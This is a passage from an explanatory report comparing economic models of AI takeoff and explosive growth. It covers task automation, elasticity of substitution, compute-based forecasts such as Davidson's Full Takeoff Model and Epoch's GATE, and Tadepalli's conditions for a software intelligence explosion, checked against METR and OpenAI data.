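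Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as task automation advances fast enough. The condition for an explosion depends on machines' share of research costs. When σ is below 1, that share falls as machines get better but rises as they take over more tasks. If the rise offsets the fall, a 1% improvement in machines keeps adding as much to research as it would if σ were 1.

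The task model gives the pace this requires. If workers are equally good at every task and machines are equally good at every task they can do, the machines' share of costs stays constant when:

growth of f/(1 − f) = (1 − σ) × growth of machine work per unit of human work

The next table starts from a field in which machines do half of the research tasks.

| Increase in machine work per researcher | Share machines must do at σ = 0.67 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.3 |
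|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 68% | 76% | 83% |
| 100 times | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 97% | 99.2% |

If machine work on research grew tenfold every year, the share of tasks left to people would soon have to fall by about 80% a year for research output to keep pace, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. With Davidson's preferred σ of 0.67, the share would have to fall by a little over half each year. The historical average across American business is a fall of 1.7% a year.

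Such speeds are conceivable within AI research, where the tasks are mostly digital and a new model can be put to work on many of them at once, but they are much harder to imagine in nursing or construction. A singularity would require more than any row of the table, because the human share must reach zero by the time machine work becomes infinite, or the last human tasks will limit growth.

The 5% of automation outside software is therefore the weakest part of the six-year result. If that share stays at 5%, infinitely productive machines would raise output in those sectors by about 8% if σ is 0.3, or 11% if σ is 0.5, after workers had moved to the remaining tasks. For growth to explode across the whole economy in six years, automation in those sectors would have to spread very quickly beyond 5%.

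### Decades or years

The two models are more alike than their forecasts are. Rearranging Jones and Tonetti's condition that Φ exceeds 1 gives a sum like the one Davidson and colleagues use, with income shares in place of automated shares.

| Feedback | Private business | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Output pays for more machines | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Output pays for research that improves machines | 0.50 | 1.21 |
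| Output pays for research that improves workers | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Total (growth explodes above 1) | 0.97 | 1.68 |

The middle row accounts for most of the difference between the two models. Jones and Tonetti's β of 3 applies to ideas in general, but one idea improves machines by several per cent. When β is measured by improvements in the machines, it is about 0.7 for private business and 0.3 for computers. The figure for computers is close to the other model's 0.2 for hardware, so the two models roughly agree on how quickly computing technology gets harder to improve.

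They use different values of σ. With Jones and Tonetti's low value, improving machines adds less and less to output until they take over more tasks. With a σ of 1, the gains from better machines don't depend on further automation. The evidence in the last section favours a value below 1 for the economy as a whole, which counts against reading the 13% threshold literally. Nobody has a comparably good estimate for tasks within AI research, where σ could be higher or lower.

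The number of technologies in a model also matters. Jones and Tonetti assume one stock of ideas and a research budget that buys the same mix of tasks as everything else, which ties the pace of AI research to the pace of automation in hospitals and on building sites. But a laboratory that wants a better algorithm mainly needs programmers and computers. Separate sectors are more realistic here, because they let AI research speed up while most of the economy doesn't change. The single stock has an advantage for questions about output. Better software doesn't by itself show anyone how to rewire an old house, and combining separate sectors with a σ of 1 lets progress in one make up too easily for slow progress in the others.

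The two timelines also start at different points. Jones and Tonetti start from past automation rates and let research raise them gradually, so their 40 years include the time it takes to automate the hard tasks. The six years in the other simulation start only after software research has been fully automated, which is modeled as a sudden shock. If full automation of software research were 15 years away, that simulation would put the singularity 21 years from now, and if AI companies achieved it in 2028, the singularity would come in 2034.

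The robots that Bayesian Investor expects by about 2030 would also be a shock, this one to f across the whole economy. A history of slow automation can't rule that out, because the data contain nothing like it. But without such a shock, or something close to it, a σ well below 1 makes a six-year explosion in output very unlikely, even if machines do all software research.

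## Compute-based models of AI takeoff

The two models in the last section take the pace of automation largely as given. AI forecasters often instead estimate the automated share, f, from the computing power used to train AI systems.

To train a language model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting text. Engineers count this work in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Around 2020, researchers found that performance improves predictably as the number of operations grows. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters combine the number of operations and the efficiency of the algorithms into one measure, called effective compute. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10²⁵ operations counts as 10²⁶ effective operations.

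### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 report presents one such model, the Full Takeoff Model. It builds on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing it would take to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms and when someone could afford it. Davidson adds the effect of AI that speeds up research before it can do all human work.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by 2020 pay) would take 10³² operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do all of them would take 10³⁶. Effective compute must therefore grow 10,000-fold during takeoff. The model gets there in small time steps, and repeats the same calculations in each:

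1. Multiply the efficiency of algorithms, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. This gives the effective compute in that run.
2. Convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. If the share rises evenly between the two reference points, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points.
3. Check that there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. There usually are. By the time a company could train AI to do everything, Davidson's figures imply enough chips for about ten trillion copies.
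4. Let AI do its share of the work in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy.
5. Work out how much algorithms, chips and output improve as a result, and start the next step with the new values.

People also put more effort into AI as its value becomes obvious. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that investment then grows faster. Without any help from AI, the ingredients of effective compute would grow as follows:

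| Ingredient | Growth after the world wakes up |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2.2 years |
| Operations per dollar | Double every 3 years at first, then faster |
| World spending on computing | Doubles every 3 years |
| Largest run's share of the world's chips | Rises quickly until it reaches a cap |

The growth in the first two rows comes from research. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research improves chips by about five doublings, while the same increase in software research spending improves algorithms by 1.25 doublings. These estimates correspond to β values of 0.2 for hardware and 0.8 for software, close to those implied by the thresholds in the last section.

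Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks and the largest run's share of chips has already reached its cap. Without AI's help in research, effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold in a year at the doubling times in the table, and the share of tasks AI can do would rise to 47%. In a post about the model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that automating 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress 1.8 times as fast. With that help, effective compute grows about 3.4-fold, and the share reaches just over 50%. The next year starts from a higher share, so AI's help is larger.

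Higher output has a smaller effect. If AI raises annual economic growth from 3% to 7%, spending on training also grows about four percentage points faster.

### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimated the length of takeoff with a toy model in which AI doesn't help at all. Giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips increases its effective compute tenfold. The remaining thousandfold increase has to come from better algorithms, better chips and more spending, which together raise effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, so it takes roughly eight years.

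| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, best guess for every input | 5 |
| Full model, median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

Without AI's help, takeoff takes 12 years in the full model, longer than in the toy version, because the full model includes more obstacles to turning investment into progress. With AI's help, it takes five years, so automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast.

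The last reduction in the estimate, from five years to three, comes from accounting for uncertainty about the inputs. Davidson's team drew the inputs at random from ranges around the best guesses, and discarded draws that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's work or 5% of AI research. This removed many cases in which AI is easy to develop but the gap is wide. The median gap fell from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, which shortened takeoff to about four years. The simulations also allowed AI research to be easier to automate than other work, which shortened takeoff by another year.

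Among the simulations that reached full automation by 2100, 10% had a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and 10% had one longer than 12.5 years. In the very fast cases, the gap is usually small and the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company can cross much of the gap by buying or borrowing more chips. Davidson's own estimates span a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. They allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the model leaves out.

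Takeoff is slower when there is a wider gap between the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks and for AI that can do all of them, but a wider gap can also bring full automation forward. If AI that can do all tasks needs 10³⁶ operations, for example, a wider gap means that AI able to do 20% of them needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

### How wide is the gap?

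The two inputs that most affect the length of takeoff are the size of the gap and the computing needed for AI that can do everything. Davidson considers any gap between tenfold and 100-million-fold plausible. In the toy model, a tenfold gap takes less than two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes more than 17.

Davidson had several kinds of evidence for the gap in 2023, all of them indirect:

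| Evidence | Implied gap |
|---|---|
| Differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3 | About 100,000-fold |
| Differences in brain size | About 100-fold |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Narrower than otherwise |
| Long tasks needing much more training than short ones | More than 100,000-fold |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Davidson compared their abilities and guessed that two improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which would require about 90,000 (300 × 300) times as much training compute. This estimate extrapolates from two systems, neither of which could do close to 20% of cognitive work.

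In the brain comparison, a 10% larger brain correlates with about five more IQ points. Extending this to a brain ten times as large gives 120 extra points, which Davidson thinks would cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large might need about 100 times as much training, because larger models also learn from more data. The correlation comes from small differences between people, so it may not hold for a tenfold difference, and Davidson calls the extrapolation "heroic".

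A more basic problem is that this comparison puts intelligence on a single scale. Machines can be far better than people at one task and useless at another, so they may do 20% of human work long before they can do the rest. Davidson suggests that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that brought them no closer to automating everything. This favours a wide gap between 20% and full automation.

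The messiness of ordinary jobs is a reason to expect a narrow gap between AI that can readily do a fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Someone who runs an office does dozens of connected tasks, and separating out the fifth that AI can do may require reorganising the whole job. If that takes longer than a year, the AI can't "readily" do those tasks by Davidson's definition. AI that needs little enough reorganisation to meet the definition may be nearly good enough to do the entire job.

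These arguments can support almost any gap in Davidson's range, and 10,000-fold is a compromise between them. They also give no reason to think that tasks are evenly spread across the gap. If most tasks become possible near the end, as happened when tractors could finally work between rows of corn, AI would help less with research in the early years and takeoff would be slower.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead bases its model on the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and how quickly that length doubles. The group uses these to forecast when AI will reach milestones such as being able to do all AI research. The most important share in this model is therefore the share of AI research that is automated, whereas Davidson's main measure covers cognitive work in the whole economy. Task length is easier to measure than a share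 of all the world's work, but forecasters still have to guess the task length at which AI could replace a researcher.

### What "readily automate" leaves out

Because "readily" refers to what organisations could do, takeoff can finish while most of them still work much as before. Davidson expects actual use to take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, compared with three for capabilities, provided people keep control of the AI. Computers and the internet took decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and firms threatened by AI will try to block it, and many people will be reluctant to let AI make important decisions.

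The Full Takeoff Model leaves out these delays, so it forecasts economic growth that is too fast. Ten years before AI could do all cognitive tasks, world output in the median simulation doubles every 21 years. The doubling time falls to 8 years five years before that point, and to about 8 months one year before. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high.

Delays matter less inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research without waiting for customers or regulators. A company may prefer to keep its best system for research and sell it later. Output would then grow slowly at first and quickly once the company released much better AI. Davidson lengthens his estimate of capabilities takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in using AI for research, moving people to new work and collecting training data.

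Davidson's model does not include data. A company might have enough computing power to train an AI accountant but no detailed records of how accountants handle unusual cases. Davidson doesn't know whether including data would lengthen or shorten takeoff, because companies might be able to collect it quickly once they were willing to pay. Data for physical work may take longer to collect, since machines have to gather much of it in the real world.

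The definition also leaves out physical tasks. In the model, machines and equipment do a fixed set of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over, which causes the four- to sixfold limit on GDP mentioned earlier. The limit for hardware research is about 100-fold, because so much of the work is cognitive. In Davidson's model, chips can therefore improve very quickly while houses and roads take almost as long to build as before.

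### Adding investors who look ahead

Davidson sets the growth of AI investment by hand and calls these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI, the research group that programmed the Full Takeoff Model, later built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which *GATE* (2025) describes in detail. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment, in this case from the expected benefits, instead of taking it as an input.

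GATE also links the automated share to effective compute:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (factors of ten crossed / factors of ten in the gap)

f₀ is the share AI can do at the start. Epoch AI chooses it so that spending on computing in the model matches real spending. If f₀ were 5% and AI had crossed two of four factors of ten, f would be 52.5%. GATE applies this formula to all labour, including physical work, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with Davidson's.

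Extra computing while an AI works can partly replace computing used to train it. In one of the paper's examples, letting a model use 100 times as much computing to think about a problem has the same effect as making its training run ten times larger. This lets AI do hard tasks sooner, but at a high cost, so GATE calculates the cost of each task separately.

A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions. Each year, the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and splits computing between training and running AI. The planner aims to give people the best consumption over their lifetimes, counting consumption about 5% less for each year it is delayed. Because the planner knows what AI will eventually be able to do, spending heavily on chips can be worthwhile years before they produce any return.

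Adjustment costs stop the planner from building everything at once. Chip factories took about two years to build on average between 1990 and 2020, and they need specialised machines that few companies make. In GATE, doubling the pace of investment raises adjustment costs 16-fold for computing and fourfold for ordinary capital. About 30% of computing hardware also wears out each year.

Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner in the default version would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. In the model, world economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

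These growth rates may seem to conflict with the earlier results on bottlenecks, since GATE also treats tasks as complements, with a default elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.61. By the formula for the output ceiling, automating 30% of tasks can raise effective labour at most 2.5-fold. Because labour has a weight of 65% in GATE, a 2.5-fold increase would raise output about 1.8-fold if other capital stayed the same. Growth of 20% a year would produce that increase in only about three years.

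The economy in GATE can keep growing quickly because the automated share, f, keeps rising. Its growth is 20% when f is 30%, but f is still on its way to much higher levels. If AI stopped improving at that point, growth would slow. The 20% growth therefore depends much more on the automation rate, x, than on the level of f.

Potlogea and Ho also tested a less favourable version of the model, in which the planner undervalues research, thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and can't move displaced workers to other jobs. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. They conclude that it is hard to justify confidence either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

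### How much weight can GATE bear?

The default model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand how investment, automation and growth affect each other, and warns against reading them as precise predictions. According to the model's documentation, the results are not the group's forecasts, and some may come from errors in the search for the best investment plan.

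The investment figure is the most serious problem. GATE's starting value for spending on computing is $200 billion a year, and the model's planner would spend about 125 times as much on AI. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little. They add that investors may know something the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of building robots or the risk of future taxes. Since forward-looking investment is GATE's main addition, a gap this large is at least as much evidence against the model as against the investors.

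If the planner doubts how far automation will go and undervalues research, the first year's investment falls from 24% of world output to 15%, still far above what investors actually spent. Real investors also can't collect all the benefits of AI, because competition passes many of them to customers. GATE has no competing companies, prices or wages, so it can't show how much this would reduce investment.

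GATE also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, so AI in the model never invents a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. This omission could make the model's growth too slow. Another could make it too fast, because AI in GATE can replace a builder without anyone first making a robot. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

### The 2023 inputs against the record

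Davidson assumed in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency had recently been doubling every two and a half years. Most measurements at the time found doubling times of one to two years, but they came from narrow tasks, and Davidson thought progress towards general AI might be slower. Davidson called the assumption conservative and estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

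Later estimates are much higher. GATE starts with efficiency doubling about once a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates efficiency gains of about sixfold a year, or a doubling in less than five months.

| Measure | Doubling every 2.5 years | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in one year | 1.3-fold | 6-fold |
| Gain in six years | 5-fold | 47,000-fold |
| Time for algorithms alone to cross a 10,000-fold gap | 33 years | 5 years |

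Using the sixfold rate in Davidson's toy model, with nothing else changed, shortens takeoff from eight years to about three, even though that model includes no help from AI with research. Takeoff in the full model would presumably be shorter than its best guess of five years. But dividing three years by the earlier speed-up of 2.5 would be a mistake, because some of the recent progress may already come from AI's help, and counting that help twice would make the estimate too short.

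Algorithmic improvement may also reach a limit. GATE's default limit is a 10,000-fold gain after 2025, which algorithms would reach in about five years if they improved sixfold each year. This limit is highly speculative, and GATE allows values from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

The faster rate also changes the starting point. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the AI company Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. With efficiency doubling every two and a half years since 2020, a 10²⁶ run would now count as about 5 × 10²⁶ effective operations, and Davidson's 20% threshold would be almost 200,000 times higher. If efficiency had instead grown sixfold every year, the same run would count as about 5 × 10³⁰, and the threshold would be only about 20 times higher. Over six years, the choice of rate makes nearly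 as much difference as the 10,000-fold gap.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The finding supports a shorter takeoff, but it doesn't show that progress sped up because AI was doing a growing share of the research, as in Davidson's model.

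Together, the new figures make the shorter half of Davidson's range more likely for capabilities. They don't narrow the range much, because the size of the gap is still a guess, and they don't show how long firms will take to adopt AI.

### Is computing still at the centre?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. He helped discover the regular relationship between computing and performance on which compute-based takeoff models rest.

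Effective compute includes algorithms by definition, but it is less useful for forecasting when they provide most of its growth. Companies can count their chips, but researchers have to estimate an algorithm's efficiency by comparing how much computing old and new models needed to reach the same performance. Effective compute then becomes mostly an estimate based on AI's past capabilities, which makes it a weaker independent guide to future ones.

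Algorithms and computing are also harder to separate than the formula implies, because many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who measured progress only in large runs would credit the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it depended on having more computing. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as they probably do, and asks them to publish the data.

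Researchers also need computing to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing doubles it. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% when the calculation includes the extra computing that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy for its faster researchers. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

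Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may therefore train a better model with no more operations than the last one, yet need far more chips for the many experiments that led to the method. The size of the largest training run, which drives the Full Takeoff Model, does not include much of that computing.

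## Automating AI research with a fixed stock of compute

New chips take a long time to make, but a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has, so the feedback loop could run fastest in AI research. If AI improved its own algorithms, and the better AI then did more of the research, progress might keep accelerating without new chips or staff. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

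In the Full Takeoff Model, the number of chips keeps growing. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) holds it fixed and applies the task model to research inside an AI company.

### Capability and efficiency

Many earlier models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, running a million copies of an AI that can't design experiments wouldn't make up for the missing skill.

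Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the automated share, f, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power used to run it, not to train it. If a new model writes better code with the same computing power, that counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability, because AI could already write code.

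Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 300. The next table shows how much research the company gets if it assigns people and chips optimally, based on the model's formula with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61.

| Work the chips can do, in researchers | Total research at f = 50% | At f = 75% | At f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
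| 300 | 315 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 1,540 | 2,810 |
| 30,000 | 568 | 2,780 | 12,800 |

If AI can only ever do half of the tasks, making it 100 times as efficient raises total research from 315 to 568. Even unlimited efficiency would raise it only to about 590, because the tasks left to humans limit the total.

Raising capability without adding chips fails for a different reason. With chips worth 300 researchers, total research cannot exceed 400, the combined work of the people and the chips. It already reaches that limit when f is 75%, so raising f to 90% adds nothing. The company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks, and it does just as well by leaving people on some of the tasks AI could do.

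### The two conditions

As in the earlier models of research, progress gets harder as technology advances:

growth of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of AI technology, R is total research and β measures how fast progress gets harder. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people, 1 − f, shrinks by μ%. With fixed chips and staff, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

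efficiency: λ × η > β

capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The efficiency condition requires the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. The capability condition requires the ceiling that human tasks put on research to rise fast enough to outweigh the same difficulty. The factor 1 − σ makes the capability condition easier to meet, because reducing the share of tasks done by humans raises the ceiling more than proportionally.

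Tadepalli calls the ratio of each left side to its right side "returns". Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both must be above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines the pace.

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, but over a period of steady growth the returns equal ratios of growth rates:

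efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = x / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Here x is the automation rate for research tasks. The expression x / (1 − σ) also appeared in the earlier formula for how much automation adds to economic growth. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous rate of 0.86. The calculations below use continuous rates.

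### From time horizons to an automation rate

There is no complete public list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates x from METR's time horizons. METR gives AI models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

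METR pays people with relevant experience to do the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. It doesn't let them use AI on most tasks. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeeded. By this measure, the best models' time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year.

To convert this into an automation rate, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The automated share then depends on how research hours are divided between short and long tasks. In METR's data, the longer tasks roughly follow a power law:

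share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), with k = 1.31

Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining work. If half of all research hours are spent on tasks longer than four hours, an AI with a four-hour horizon leaves 50% of the work to people. An eight-hour horizon leaves 20%, and a 16-hour horizon leaves about 8%.

The automation rate, x, is k times the growth rate of the horizon, or about 2.5. However, part of that growth came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Counting only that share reduces x to 1.16. At that rate, the human share of research shrinks by 69% a year, compared with 1.7% a year for American business since 1950. Capability returns are then 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45.

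The power law is a weak point because Tadepalli fitted it to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers k to 0.52, which would cut capability returns to about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged. At the recent pace, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would grow past the longest of these tasks in less than nine months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

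METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with a clear scope and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with AI companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect x, which depends only on growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. If that continued, x would be lower.

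### Is efficiency improving fast enough?

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth:

| What researchers measured | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image recognition to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
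| Gains in language models that don't depend on the size of the training run | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate based on running costs gets half the weight because it is the only one that measures the right kind of efficiency. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain each year, so efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for progress to keep accelerating.

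The lowest estimate deserves more attention than a weight of one sixth gives it. If many past gains depended on ever larger training runs, efficiency would improve more slowly once a company stopped adding chips. Using the sixfold yearly gain from the last section would instead raise efficiency returns to about 2.1, although that figure measures the efficiency of training models, not the efficiency of running them.

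Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges:

| | Baseline | Median | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The ranges cover disagreements between published estimates, and the inputs come from different periods. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared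 with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Nobody has estimated σ for tasks within AI research, so Tadepalli uses GATE's value of 0.61. The choice matters less here than in the models of the whole economy. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, capability returns would still be about 1.9, and efficiency returns don't depend on σ.

The model also treats AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions as only a gain in efficiency. Because people always keep some tasks in the model, it can't describe what happens after AI takes over research completely.

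### Experiments need chips too

The most important omission in Tadepalli's model is the computing power needed for experiments, since chips in the model only run AI researchers. If experiments already use every spare chip, AI that proposes ten times as many ideas mostly lengthens the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power. They use data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and get two contradictory answers. When they count all the computing used for research, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead allow for the size of the most advanced models, the estimate is −0.10. An elasticity can't really be negative, but this is within the margin of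 error of zero, the value for things that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If the elasticity is zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. Suppose a company's computing power and its largest training run both grow tenfold. The company can do ten times as much research computing, but if an idea has to work at full size before anyone can trust it, the company can run no more useful experiments than before.

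*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds it unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. It also cites estimates that put the returns to AI research between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggest that diminishing returns alone would not prevent an explosion. Those estimates cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent one.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent experience rules out the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, because AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without computing power holding it back. Davidson still finds it plausible that experiments will become a bottleneck later, and considers an explosion far from inevitable. The evidence is weaker for a fixed stock of chips, because AI companies kept adding computing power as their research sped up.

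The formula for software progress in the last section, from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, implies an elasticity of 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. By that formula, with fixed chips, doubling the pace of research takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and making it ten times as fast takes 66 times as much. So even if research has sped up modestly so far, speeding it up further could be much harder.

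OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This suggests that losing a given percentage of the chips would hurt somewhat more than losing the same percentage of the staff. But the question was hypothetical, and it concerned today's mix of people and chips, not one with 66 times as much labour.

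### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tests the capability condition more directly than METR's tasks do, by estimating how often coding agents complete real research tasks without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March 2026 | In October 2026 | Yearly fall in the share not completed unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
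| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 39% |

The last column extends the seven-month change to a full year. If tasks that agents can't finish unaided count as human work, the human share is shrinking very fast by historical standards. But METR's time horizons imply a fall of about 92% a year before the adjustment for larger training runs. Putting OpenAI's figures into Tadepalli's formula, with the other inputs unchanged, gives capability returns of only about 0.7 to 0.8, which would be too low to meet the capability condition.

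This rough calculation may be too pessimistic. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which hides some of the progress, and OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the figures. An agent that needed one small correction also counts as having failed to work unaided. On the other hand, the figures omit work that researchers don't give to agents. The calculation is still a good reason to doubt that capability is as safely above the threshold as the baseline of 3.45 suggests.

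Success also varies widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% that involved writing code to run models for users. Task length therefore can't be the only thing that determines what AI can do, although Tadepalli's conversion assumes it is. If AI improves slowly at the harder types of work, people will keep more tasks than the time horizon predicts.

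In its first *Research acceleration* post, from September 2026, OpenAI also predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more as other limits ease. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. In the previous six months, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

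These success rates don't measure efficiency. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Some of that increase may have come from agents needing less computing power for the same work, but OpenAI could also have used more chips. Testing the efficiency condition would require data on how much computing power each generation of models needs to complete the same research task.

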